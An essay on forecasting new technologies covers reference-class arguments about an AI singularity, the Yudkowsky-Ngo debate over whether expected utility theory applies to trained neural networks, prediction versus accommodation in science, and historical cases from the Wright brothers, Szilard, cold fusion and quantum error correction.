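In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), the LessWrong user taw used the outside view to argue against the idea of a singularity, a sudden transformation of the world that some people expect from AI systems able to improve themselves. taw argued that this idea belongs to a huge class of beliefs that a new world, good or evil, is coming, and that every such belief so far has failed.

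Even if the count is right, a long run of failed predictions makes the next one unlikely to be right, but not impossible. The class also includes beliefs with very different grounds. A prophet who reads the date of the apocalypse in scripture and an engineer who extends a measured trend may both be wrong, but probably for different reasons. A correct prediction of human extinction also could never be counted as a success, because nobody would be left to record it.

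Robin Hanson preferred to compare with past occasions when growth suddenly became much faster. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) gives Hanson's figures. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and that of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. These three changes cut the doubling time by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 60. If another change cut 15 years by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's estimate was one to two weeks.

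This class has only three jumps, and the quantity that doubles changes from brains to people to economic output. It is also little help in predicting the date. In an earlier essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson used historical growth to suggest that a much faster economy might arrive in about a century and a half.

Yudkowsky answered with his own class, large changes in how the world produces complex designs. It contains the origin of life and the point when humans began designing things alongside evolution. Anyone who expected things to continue much as before would have been badly wrong both times. He meant to show that each side can choose a class to suit what it already believes, not to make a serious forecast, and he called the resulting argument "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life, the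 invention of farming or a failed prophecy.

He accepts the outside view for homework, where each new essay is much like many earlier ones. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. In the 2024 dialogue, he says this kind of forecast requires that there be only one defensible reference class and that the new case be about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. Advanced AI fails at least the first condition, since taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky each found a different class for it.

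Hanson replied that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, since he had spent years debating the details. He sees inside and outside views as the ends of a scale. Near the outside end, people use simple categories that have proved useful in many fields, and near the inside end they use more specialised concepts and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to show how well other people had done with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to close off debate, but maintained that he had done so in one post by treating any appeal to details as a likely excuse.

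Hanson's request is fair. Yudkowsky said he would rather reason about causes and settle for weak, vague predictions, such as that some AI system will eventually improve itself very fast. That avoids false precision, but a prediction with no date is hard to score and can go unrefuted for a long time even if it is poor.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the term "outside view" has become part of the problem. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he recalls someone telling him that people must use the outside view to predict a sudden take-off in AI because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, since the method works best when there are many past cases. He had heard people use "outside view" for extending a trend, trusting experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views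 both included the same well-known forecast of AI progress. His impression was that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class.

Kokotajlo recommends dropping the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and naming the method instead. Someone who says "this sounds weird to me" then can't present that reaction as if Kahneman's research supported it. A critical reviewer found the distinction useful and thought people should ask what a speaker means by it, just as they keep using the word "truth" even though others misuse it. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal sensible but stood by his own. The reviewer's advice seems enough for careful speakers, but it depends on someone remembering to ask.

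### A poor class against a good story

taw had a second argument, which doesn't depend on finding the right class. People are so bad at reasoning from details, taw wrote, that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view anyone can realistically expect. Kahneman's textbook shows how this could be true. If Fox had known nothing about curriculum projects and had used the average time for textbooks of every kind, he might have said four years. That would have been only half the true figure, but still much closer to it than the team's detailed estimate.

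A rough class of past cases can also protect people from a one-sided discussion. In the interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson describes small groups that adopt an unlikely view and develop it in great detail. Outsiders can't answer every detail, so they mostly discuss whether the basic idea is plausible. If outsiders deferred whenever insiders had more to say, they would have to believe many false things, since people who think the US government staged the September 11 attacks also have plenty of details.

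But a textbook takes longer than planned for much the same reasons as other books do, and nearly all the errors go in one direction. With a new technology, a poorly chosen reference class can make a forecast wrong by a factor of hundreds, as in the flying machine table, and in either direction. For example, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) reports that Hanson, taking an outside view, thought the AI boom looked like earlier ones and expected AI to be at least a century away. Progress since then has made a century look far too long. A single forecast, whether this one or the lucky one about a textbook, is too little evidence to judge the method.

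taw asked whether there was any evidence that Yudkowsky's vague causal reasoning did better than chance. Hanson was doubtful too, but said he would defer to systematic data, and he described what they should contain: a set of topics with dates, the view that each style of reasoning suggested at the time, and what people now think about who was right.

For that test to be fair, the researchers would have to include technologies that failed as well as those that succeeded. Several people would choose reference classes for each technology without knowing the outcome, while others forecast from the mechanism. The researchers could then score both groups' probabilities against what happened. If the people choosing classes disagreed by factors of a hundred, as they easily could about flying machines, that would count against taw's claim even before the forecasts were scored. If they mostly agreed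 and were more accurate than the people forecasting from the mechanism, Yudkowsky would have to explain why AI should be an exception.

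## What a theory must show before it is trusted without a demonstration

When past cases give no clear answer about a new machine, people have to rely partly on theory, and some theories deserve far more trust than others. People can reject a perpetual motion machine without testing it, but doctors should have waited for a trial before suppressing extra heartbeats. In a long written conversation about advanced AI in 2021, Yudkowsky argued about a theory somewhere between these two with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was less pessimistic about the risks.

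They were discussing expected utility theory. An agent that follows it gives each outcome a number, called the utility, for how much it wants that outcome. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose a commuter values arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 0. If the train is on time 90 percent of the time and the car 60 percent, the train scores 9 and the car 6, so she takes the train. Yudkowsky thinks that any mind good enough at solving new problems will plan roughly like this, and his fear that people will lose control of advanced AI rests largely on that belief.

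### Ngo asks for a prediction

Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with the theory. Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna but also got people to the Moon, so he thought planning towards outcomes must be a simple pattern that extends to new problems. Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions, not evidence in general.

Yudkowsky answered that utility theory seldom makes new predictions, because common sense already leads people to the same ones. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which explains human desires by natural selection and predicts that people will enjoy sex. A sceptic can dismiss that prediction as too obvious to count, but Yudkowsky said that if natural selection had not shaped people's desires, they might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. His examples for utility theory were equally obvious.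 People want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, he will look for another.

Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is important evidence. But people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and he thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to be useful where nobody had thought to apply it, as evolution and probability have been.

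Yudkowsky made one advance prediction, that a large neural network trained until it solves many new problems will choose between plans by giving weights to outcomes and to the ways of reaching them, then multiplying the weights. Ngo pointed out that this was still unconfirmed. AI systems that solve new problems now exist, so researchers can start to test the prediction, but Yudkowsky qualified it with "by default, usually, roughly", which allows many exceptions.

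Yudkowsky's best reply was that there are only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He argued that people who modestly refuse to theorise about them will rely on some other theory without stating it. Ngo, however, thought that having so few examples made it a serious omission that nobody had successfully used the theory to predict anything about them.

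Yudkowsky didn't claim certainty. He said that if the question had been about thermodynamics, he would simply have told Ngo that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. On AI, he compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who should walk in the direction that seems to be north, but with less confidence than if he had a map. This is sensible, but he had also put the chance that some unexpected development would save humanity at under 10 percent, partly because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. That estimate is very confident given the uncertainty he acknowledged.

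### Bacteria and heat engines

In the discussion below the dialogue, the researcher John Wentworth gave the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. Suppose a bacterium can turn chemical A into chemical B using a unit of energy, and can turn B back into A without using any. Running both reactions at once would only waste energy. Wentworth extended this to any number of chemicals. He predicted that, at any given time, an observer could assign each chemical a value so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

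Let a, b and e be the values of A, B and a unit of energy. The cell may run the first reaction only if a + e ≤ b, and the second only if b ≤ a. Both conditions can hold only if

e ≤ 0

which would mean that energy is worth nothing to the cell. A bacterium that needs energy should therefore shut down one of the two reactions, and which one depends on whether A or B is more plentiful.

This prediction is stricter than Yudkowsky's remarks about people. If a man turns down money to keep his honour, anyone can say afterwards that he valued his honour more. But a bacterium has hundreds of reactions, and a single set of values has to fit them all. Wentworth also sketched a probabilistic version, in which an organism values stored fat by its average worth across the environments it might meet.

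Wentworth expected occasional exceptions, and wrote that a cell that broke the rule was probably doing something useful that biologists hadn't yet understood. A reader objected that no failed prediction would then count against the theory. Wentworth replied that his explanation of the exceptions was also a prediction, and that if biologists studied an exception and found it did nothing useful, that would count heavily against the theory.

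Suppose biologists would find a hidden use for 90 percent of exceptions if the theory is right, and for 50 percent if it is wrong. Each use they find would multiply the odds that the theory is right by 1.8. Each exception for which they find no use would divide those odds by 5, so three in a row would divide them by 125. The test works only if someone decides in advance how long to search. Otherwise, a defender of the theory can always say that the biologists haven't looked hard enough. Part of the prediction also wasn't new, since biologists already knew of wasteful loops like this, which they call futile cycles, and have found that some produce heat.

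Another reader compared this with the way physicists treat heat engines. The second law of thermodynamics limits the efficiency of any heat engine to

1 − T_cold / T_hot

where the temperatures, measured from absolute zero, are those between which the engine works. Between 500 and 300 kelvin the limit is 40 percent. If an inventor showed this reader an engine that reached 50 percent, he would suspect a hidden source of energy before he suspected thermodynamics. Someone else added that the limit covers only heat engines. This matters, because a fuel cell makes electricity without first turning its fuel into heat, and can beat 40 percent without breaking any law.

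It is reasonable to doubt the demonstration here because engineers have tested the law on a great many engines and can test the doubt too. Suppose the engine weighs 10 kilograms and produces 100 watts more than the law allows. Even if it were made entirely of batteries, which store about 0.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, it could hold only 3 kilowatt-hours, enough to supply the extra power for 30 hours. If it is still producing that power after a month, the sceptic needs a better explanation than hidden batteries. The reader accepted that he would be convinced by enough such engines, or by a new theory that explained both them and the old results.

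In the 1920s, physicists found that energy seemed to go missing in some radioactive decays, and Niels Bohr was prepared to give up strict conservation of energy. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle carried the energy away. The proposal looked like a convenient excuse until 1956, when experimenters detected the particle, now called the neutrino.

dxu, another participant in the discussion, thought that a theory can be strong enough to make questions about advance predictions mostly beside the point. Conservation of energy follows from a theorem of the mathematician Emmy Noether, provided that the laws of physics stay the same over time. A critic therefore has to find a fault in the derivation or show that the laws do change. Similarly, dxu argued, anyone who thinks a deep theory doesn't apply to AI should name the difference that makes it fail.

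Ngo replied that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have also proposed grand theories connecting advanced AI with capitalism or symbolic logic, and most such theories are flexible enough to "predict" almost anything. An outsider without time to master them all needs a way to tell them apart. Ngo said that asking him how expected utility theory fails for AI was a little like asking how fluid dynamics fails for the economy. Knowing that money flows doesn't tell anyone which movements of money the theory rules out.

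Yudkowsky thought Ngo should ask how we know that a real system resembles the abstraction, rather than whether the abstraction is powerful. Newton, for example, had to show that the planets moved as his equations required, but he didn't have to prove the worth of calculus. That seems like the right question, but asking it doesn't make Yudkowsky's argument convincing. Physicists have checked very carefully that the laws of physics don't drift over time, but there has been far less testing of whether trained neural networks weigh outcomes as expected utility theory requires.

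### Predicting a result or fitting one

Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating it, which means fitting a result already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports that William Whewell thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists.

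A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher supports Whewell. One person watches 99 coin tosses, lists the results, and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the 100th toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person must have some method that works.

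Marc Lange changed the example so that the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people then seem about equally believable when they say what comes next, although only one of them predicted the first 99. Predicting the tosses mattered in the original example because it showed that something connected them, which anyone can see in Lange's version from the pattern itself.

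John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill. He argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and that those reasons provide the extra support. Deborah Mayo gives the example of a teacher who calculates the average test score of her class. The teacher bases her claim entirely on the data, and it could hardly be better supported.

John Worrall's account explains most of these cases. He asks whether scientists needed the result to set an adjustable part of the theory. Physicists used the bright and dark bands in one experiment to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. Those bands gave little support to the idea that light is a wave, because another pattern would have given another wavelength. But the wave theory also implies a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, and scientists didn't have to adjust anything in the theory to get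 this result. On Worrall's view, the spot would support the theory just as strongly if people had known about it for centuries.

Whether a story came before the evidence still matters when somebody could have shaped it to fit. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) works through a hypothetical murder case closely based on a real one. The early evidence makes it 97 percent likely that the defendant is the killer. He then says that he saw a Samoan man do it, in a city where about 1 percent of people are Pacific Islanders. Unidentified DNA from the scene has a profile that would be about 300 times more likely if it came from a Samoan than from someone of another ethnic group. If the defendant told his story before he knew about the DNA, the probability of his guilt falls to 36 percent. If he already knew, it stays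 above 90 percent, since a guilty man would have told the same story.

Mortera and Thompson add that people can also shape new evidence to fit a theory. An inventor who predicts a result and then measures it himself may see what he expects, so the older evidence can be better.

Ngo was right to treat the lack of advance predictions as a warning, but a theory can do without them if it fits many known facts and has little room for adjustment. By this standard, Yudkowsky's facts about people are weak support for his theory. They are strong evidence against the idea that minds want things at random, but hardly any evidence against the idea that people follow a mixture of habits, rules and rough planning, because such people would also look for ways around a regulation.

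### When nobody can find an alternative

Some physicists have worked for decades on theories that nobody can test yet. The best known is string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and aims to account for all the forces of nature. The philosopher Richard Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argues that such theories can still merit some trust, but only in the sense that their probability can rise without a test. He accepts that no theory in any science has been conclusively established this way.

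Dawid sets three conditions. The support must come from observations of the world, which can include the outcome of a search for other theories, and not from the theory's beauty or a physicist's gut feeling. A further hypothesis must link the observation to the theory's chances of success. And the theory must be expected to make testable predictions eventually.

He thinks three arguments meet these conditions. The first is that scientists have looked long and hard for alternatives and found none. The second is that similar theories in the same field have usually succeeded when tested. The third is that the theory explains things it wasn't designed to explain. He considers each argument too weak alone and wants at least two together.

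The argument from missing alternatives relies on the linking hypothesis that few theories could fit the known facts. Suppose physicists think it equally likely that one theory could fit them or that ten could, and that one of the candidates is right, with each equally likely to be the right one. The theory they already have then has a 55 percent chance of being right (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1). If they search for rivals and find none, that chance rises to about 85 percent if the search had a 20 percent chance of missing all nine rivals, if they existed. It rises to only about 56 percent if the search was so narrow that it had a 95 percent chance of missing them all.

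Daniele Oriti, a physicist who works on quantum gravity, thinks that searches for rival theories are often narrow in practice. In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), he points out that scientists can always add requirements until only one theory is left. They may also dismiss a rival because few people have had the time or money to develop it. The argument that a theory has no alternatives then merely restates what most researchers in the field already believe and discourages them from looking further. Oriti recommends developing as many rivals as possible, especially when tests are scarce.

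Oriti also cites the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who argues that scientists have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few good theories, and their successors later found others that fitted the old evidence equally well. Dawid can answer that a field's own record shows whether its searches for alternatives were good enough, but choosing that record raises the reference class problem again. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) calls general relativity an awkward precedent, because Einstein checked the theory against Mercury's orbit as he developed it, and there were rival theories at the time.

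A similar objection applies to dxu's demand that critics of a deep theory say exactly where it fails. If hundreds of researchers with different ideas about how minds work had looked for a difference that matters for AI and found none, that would be good evidence that none exists. The failure of a few people to think of one during an online discussion is much weaker evidence.

### Tests worth keeping

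Before people rely on a theory in place of a demonstration, it should have succeeded on problems it was not built to solve. Conservation of energy easily meets this standard, since it has held for engines, living cells and atomic nuclei. Expected utility theory has some successes of this kind, such as methods for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. But programmers build those methods to maximise utility, so they don't show that a network trained in some other way will maximise utility.

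A theory's supporters should state when it would fail and what else must be true for it to apply. Yudkowsky had argued for years that AI could become vastly more capable by improving itself. In his dialogue with Ngo, he admitted overlooking a duller possibility, that developers would first make rapid progress just by using far more computing power. He called his original argument correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that such an argument becomes incorrect if it depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else will make the theory less relevant. An engineer who shows that a rocket can reach orbit doesn't need that assumption, because the claim is only about what is possible, not what will happen first.

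Finally, the new case should be similar to cases in which people have tested the theory. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, show on a small scale why this matters. They trained a neural network to recognise cancer in tissue images from one Dutch hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on new slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on slides from another hospital, which stained its tissue differently. They argue that most of such models' correct answers are closer to accommodation than to prediction, because the new inputs share so many patterns with the training data.

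The drop was small because the second hospital was still looking for the same disease in the same kind of tissue. Tsiolkovsky's rocket was also a short step, since people had tested the conservation of momentum on many other moving objects. The step from humans to a far more capable AI system is much longer, because the system would differ from people in origin and training as well as ability. Researchers could shorten it by predicting how a series of increasingly capable networks will choose between plans, and checking each prediction before training the next network.

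## How early judgements about flight, nuclear power and other technologies turned out

Between 1900 and 1903, the Wright brothers calculated what each glider should lift, measured what it did lift, and corrected their figures before building the next one. Meanwhile, several eminent scientists argued that nobody would fly. That argument and several like it ended long ago, so we can check how well theory and past results served the people who relied on them.

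### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

In September 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as big as the other in every dimension. The bigger one weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice the weight. He concluded that the first successful flying machine would be the smallest possible, made by a watchmaker and able to carry nothing heavier than an insect. To carry a man, he thought, inventors would need "some new metal or some new force".

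Newcomb's geometry was right, but he left out speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine with doubled dimensions can carry its weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast. That takes roughly 11 times the power (8 × 1.4) from an engine 8 times as heavy. Size is therefore a handicap, and with any given kind of engine there is a size beyond which a machine can't hold itself up. But Newcomb never worked out whether that limit was above or below the weight of a man. He wrote that experiments on air resistance would let people calculate the wing area needed for a given weight, but he didn't do the calculation himself.

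Newcomb also argued that science's many past wonders were a poor reason to expect flight, because flight was "a wonder long sought and never found". He thought, too, that a flying machine would drop as soon as its engine stopped. But the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had already made about 2,000 glides without an engine in the 1890s, and Wilbur Wright had glided more than 300 feet the month before Newcomb's article appeared.

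Newcomb returned to the subject in October 1903. A newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, describes his example of a machine small enough to fit in a match case that might carry a button around a room. He hesitated to say that a machine of any size could carry a person, and he thought balloons more promising. Today in Science History quotes a more hopeful sentence from the same article, in which he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would find natural forces that let people fly between continents. After Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled Newcomb's firmer verdict that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. The Wrights had used spruce, cotton cloth and a petrol engine, with no new metals or forces.

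The physicist Lord Kelvin was just as doubtful and gave less of an argument. When he declined to join the Aeronautical Society in 1896, he wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any flight except ballooning. The outcomes of actual attempts were also discouraging. On 7 October 1903, a full-sized machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. A New York Times editorial guessed that success would take between one and ten million years, but the Wrights flew 69 days later.

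### Repairing the lift formula

The brothers had something Newcomb lacked, a formula with numbers in it:

lift = k × V² × A × C

V is the airspeed in miles per hour and A is the wing area in square feet. The constant k is the force in pounds on one square foot of flat plate facing a wind of one mile per hour. C, the lift coefficient, is the share of that force that a wing turns into lift, and depends on the wing's shape and angle to the wind. According to NASA, published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005. Lilienthal had used 0.005, so the Wrights did too.

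In August 1901, Wright (1901), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, compared the latest glider's performance with Lilienthal's tables. The wings had an area of 290 square feet, and the glider and pilot together weighed 240 pounds. At 17 miles an hour and an angle of a little over 3 degrees, the tables gave a coefficient of about 0.57. The formula then gives

0.005 × 17² × 290 × 0.57 ≈ 239 pounds

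which is just enough. On these figures the glider should have come down at a slope of about 4 degrees, but Wright didn't think it could do better than 8 in still air. With k at 0.0033, the same sum gives

0.0033 × 17² × 290 × 0.57 ≈ 158 pounds

so a third of the weight has nothing holding it up. The glider would have to fly at about 21 miles an hour instead of 17.

The brothers found the error after testing a small curved wing against a flat plate. They mounted both on a bicycle wheel, fixed it to the front of a bicycle, and rode through calm air to find the angle at which the two balanced. According to Lilienthal's table, this should have been 5 degrees, but it was 18. The wing was much worse than the table implied, yet it beat a flat surface by more than their own glides had led them to expect. In a second *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), written that October, Wright traced this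 second discrepancy to the constant. He looked up measurements by Langley, the US Weather Bureau and the English meteorologist William Dines, which came to about two thirds of the old value, and adopted 0.0033. The modern value is 0.00326. Centennial of Flight's *The Wright Story* credits the new constant to the brothers' own flight data, but the letter shows that other people's published results helped him choose it.

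The new constant explained only part of the missing lift. According to NASA's account of the wind tunnel, the 1901 glider produced a third of the lift predicted. Correcting k reduces the prediction by only a third, so the coefficients must also have been about double their true values. To measure them, the brothers built a wooden box with a fan at one end and a balance inside. The balance compared a model wing's lift directly with the force on a flat plate, so an error in k could not affect the result. They made between 100 and 200 models from strips of steel, then tested about 30 in detail, changing one feature at a time.

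Wright had written in October that he was "absolutely certain" Lilienthal's table was seriously wrong. The tunnel tests showed that the table was accurate for Lilienthal's wings, which were short with curved outlines. The brothers had misapplied it to their own wings, which were long, thin rectangles.

The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had 510 square feet of wing and weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. At 30 miles an hour, with a lift coefficient of 0.5, the corrected lift formula gives 757 pounds. The old constant would have given almost 1,150, and a designer who trusted it would have made the wings a third too small. But someone who judged only by outcomes might have given up after the 1901 glider's poor performance. The formula had the right form, and the brothers needed measurements to make it useful.

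They could not tell from any of this when they would succeed. Wilbur recalled in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years after that prediction.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association that getting useful energy from atoms was moonshine. Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), a short report cabled to New Zealand, reports that he said experiments had proved such hopes false. According to a fuller account, he was speaking only of the means and knowledge available at the time.

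With that qualification he was right. Physicists split nuclei by firing protons at them, but protons and nuclei both carry positive charge and repel each other, so nearly all the protons miss. Suppose, in round numbers close to those of the 1932 experiments on lithium, that accelerating each proton takes half a million electronvolts, that one in 100 million splits a nucleus, and that each split releases 17 million electronvolts. The experimenter then puts in about 3 million times as much energy as comes out, and nobody has made a power station that works this way.

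The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was in London and read about the speech. In *England 1933*, he recalls walking through the streets thinking about Rutherford's remark when it occurred to him how a chain reaction might work. American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction* dates the idea to 12 September, the day after the speech. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could set off another reaction, and nobody would have to keep supplying protons. When each neutron leads on average to k new ones, the number after n rounds is multiplied by

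kⁿ

(This k is unrelated to the constant in the lift formula.) If k is 2, one neutron becomes about 10²⁴ after 80 rounds, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If k is 0.9, a thousand neutrons fall to less than one over the same 80 rounds.

Szilard had found a gap in Rutherford's argument, but he didn't know of an element that would sustain a chain reaction. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes his patent on the idea, which the British patent office accepted in 1936 and kept secret at his request until 1949. He tried several elements without success and was ready to drop the patent in December 1938, just as Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were discovering that neutrons split uranium. For five years, the theory showed only that a chain reaction would work if a suitable element existed, so a careful person in 1935 could have called it possible but hardly likely.

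Even after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi, who knew more about neutrons than almost anyone, thought a chain reaction in uranium was a remote possibility. Szilard later recalled that the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant that people might die of it. Within weeks, experiments in New York showed that uranium gives off about two neutrons each time it splits. A single success can't show whether ten percent was a poor estimate or a fair one given what Fermi knew at the time.

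Fermi then worked as the Wrights had. His team built about 30 small piles of uranium and graphite, too small to keep a reaction going, and measured how many neutrons survived in each. From this he predicted how many layers a full-sized pile would need. On 2 December 1942, under the stands of a Chicago sports ground, the full-sized pile sustained a reaction with k at about 1.0006. The small piles had already removed most of the doubt by then. The American Nuclear Society says that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, which is true of the full-sized pile.

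### When a result seems to break the rules

Theory and outcomes can also clash the other way round, when somebody reports a success that ought to be impossible. On 12 December 1901 Guglielmo Marconi said that he had heard, in Newfoundland, a signal from his transmitter in Cornwall, about 3,400 kilometres away. Radio waves, like light, travel in straight lines through empty space. A straight line between the two stations would run under the Atlantic, and at its deepest it would be

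d² / 8R = 3,400² / (8 × 6,371) ≈ 227 kilometres

below the surface, where d is the distance and R is the radius of the Earth. Waves bend slightly around obstacles, but mathematicians who studied the question over the following years found that they would not bend nearly enough.

The demonstration was weak as well. Marconi and an assistant had listened through an earpiece for three faint clicks they expected to hear, and they made no recording. Some engineers still doubt that the clicks were real. Two months later, Marconi crossed the Atlantic on a liner with a receiver that printed messages from Cornwall on paper tape at distances of up to about 2,500 kilometres. In 1902 Oliver Heaviside and Arthur Kennelly separately suggested that an electrically conducting layer high in the atmosphere sends the waves back down. Edward Appleton and Miles Barnett confirmed the layer's existence by experiment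 in 1924. The known laws of physics were correct, but people had wrongly assumed, without testing it, that the upper atmosphere had no effect on radio.

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced something that looked similar. They had run a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The palladium electrode gave off more heat than they could explain, and they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside it. At room temperature the nuclei repel each other far too strongly for that to happen at a noticeable rate. The theory also supplied a second check. Each fusion should release about 3.7 million electronvolts, and about half of them should release a neutron. One watt is 6.2 × 10¹² million electronvolts a second, so one watt of fusion heat requires

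6.2 × 10¹² / 3.7 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹²

fusions a second, and more than 800 billion neutrons. Anyone who stood next to the apparatus for a few hours would have received a dangerous dose of radiation. Fleischmann and Pons reported tens of thousands of neutrons a second and were in good health.

Teams at Caltech, MIT and Britain's Harwell laboratory looked for cold fusion with better instruments and did not find it. A group funded by Google tried again for several years and reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it had found nothing either. In 2025 some of the same researchers reported that packing palladium with deuterium raised the rate of fusion by about 15 percent. However, they were also firing fast deuterium ions at the metal, and they used vastly more energy than the fusion released.

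The EmDrive was a closed copper cone full of microwaves, which its inventor, Roger Shawyer, said would push a spacecraft along without throwing anything out behind it. That would break the conservation of momentum. A NASA laboratory nevertheless reported in 2016 a thrust of 1.2 millinewtons for each kilowatt of power, about 360 times what a beam of light of the same power would give. If the thrust were real and stayed constant, a spacecraft moving faster than

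1,000 watts / 0.0012 newtons ≈ 833,000 metres per second

would gain energy faster than its power supply provided it. The EmDrive would then be another of Joseph Newman's motors. Martin Tajmar's team in Dresden found a similar thrust even when very little microwave power reached the cone, and suspected that the cables were interacting with the Earth's magnetic field. In 2021 the team traced the effect NASA had seen to parts of the apparatus that warmed up and bent. With a better mounting, the thrust disappeared.

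As with the heart drugs and the prayer trial, no fixed rule for ranking theory and results would have been right every time, but some early clues were useful. Marconi's signals became clearer as his equipment improved, while the heat reported from cold fusion and the thrust reported from the EmDrive faded. The objection to Marconi depended on a guess about the upper atmosphere, whereas the EmDrive conflicted with conservation of momentum, which physicists had tested in many kinds of collision. Cold fusion was an intermediate case because physicists knew much less about nuclei packed inside metals than about momentum, so it was reasonable for laboratories to spend a few months checking and then stop when they found nothing.

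### Quantum computers and the error threshold

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a machine could factor large numbers quickly and so break much of the encryption in everyday use. But qubits are fragile. A good one makes an error about once in a thousand operations, and factoring a large number takes billions. Engineers protect ordinary data by keeping several copies and comparing them, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and measuring a qubit disturbs it. In 1996 two leading experimenters, Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, asked in *Physics Today* whether quantum computing was a dream or a nightmare, and leaned towards the latter.

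Shor and Andrew Steane had already found a way round the copying problem. They spread one "logical" qubit over several physical ones and measured only whether groups of them agreed, which reveals an error without revealing the data. In the next few years, several groups proved threshold theorems. If physical errors are rarer than a certain threshold and nearly independent of each other, engineers can make logical errors as rare as they like by adding qubits. In the design that Google uses, the rate is roughly

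logical error = a × (p / p_t)^((d + 1) / 2)

where p is the physical error rate, p_t is the threshold, a is a constant, and d is an odd number that measures the size of the code. A code of size d needs about 2d² qubits. If p is half the threshold, each step from 3 to 5 to 7 halves the logical error. If p is twice the threshold, each step doubles it, and adding qubits makes everything worse.

Sceptics accept the theorems but doubt that real devices can meet their conditions. The mathematician Gil Kalai argues that noise in real devices will always be too strong, and too correlated between qubits, for the method to work at a useful scale. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that a machine with 1,000 qubits has about 10³⁰⁰ continuous quantities to control, far more than the number of particles in the visible universe. He added that no real device meets a theorem's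 assumptions exactly. The usual answer is that engineers don't have to control those quantities one by one, and that the theorems allow for small imperfections. For more than twenty years experiments couldn't settle the dispute, because the available qubits were too noisy for a larger code to help much.

In December 2024 Google's researchers reported in *Nature* that they had built quantum error-correcting codes of size 3, 5 and 7, and that each increase in size cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest code used 101 qubits, had an error rate of 0.143 percent per cycle, and preserved its data 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit on the chip. If the same factor holds for larger codes, reaching one error in a million cycles would take ten more increases, to size 27, or about 1,460 physical qubits for each logical one.

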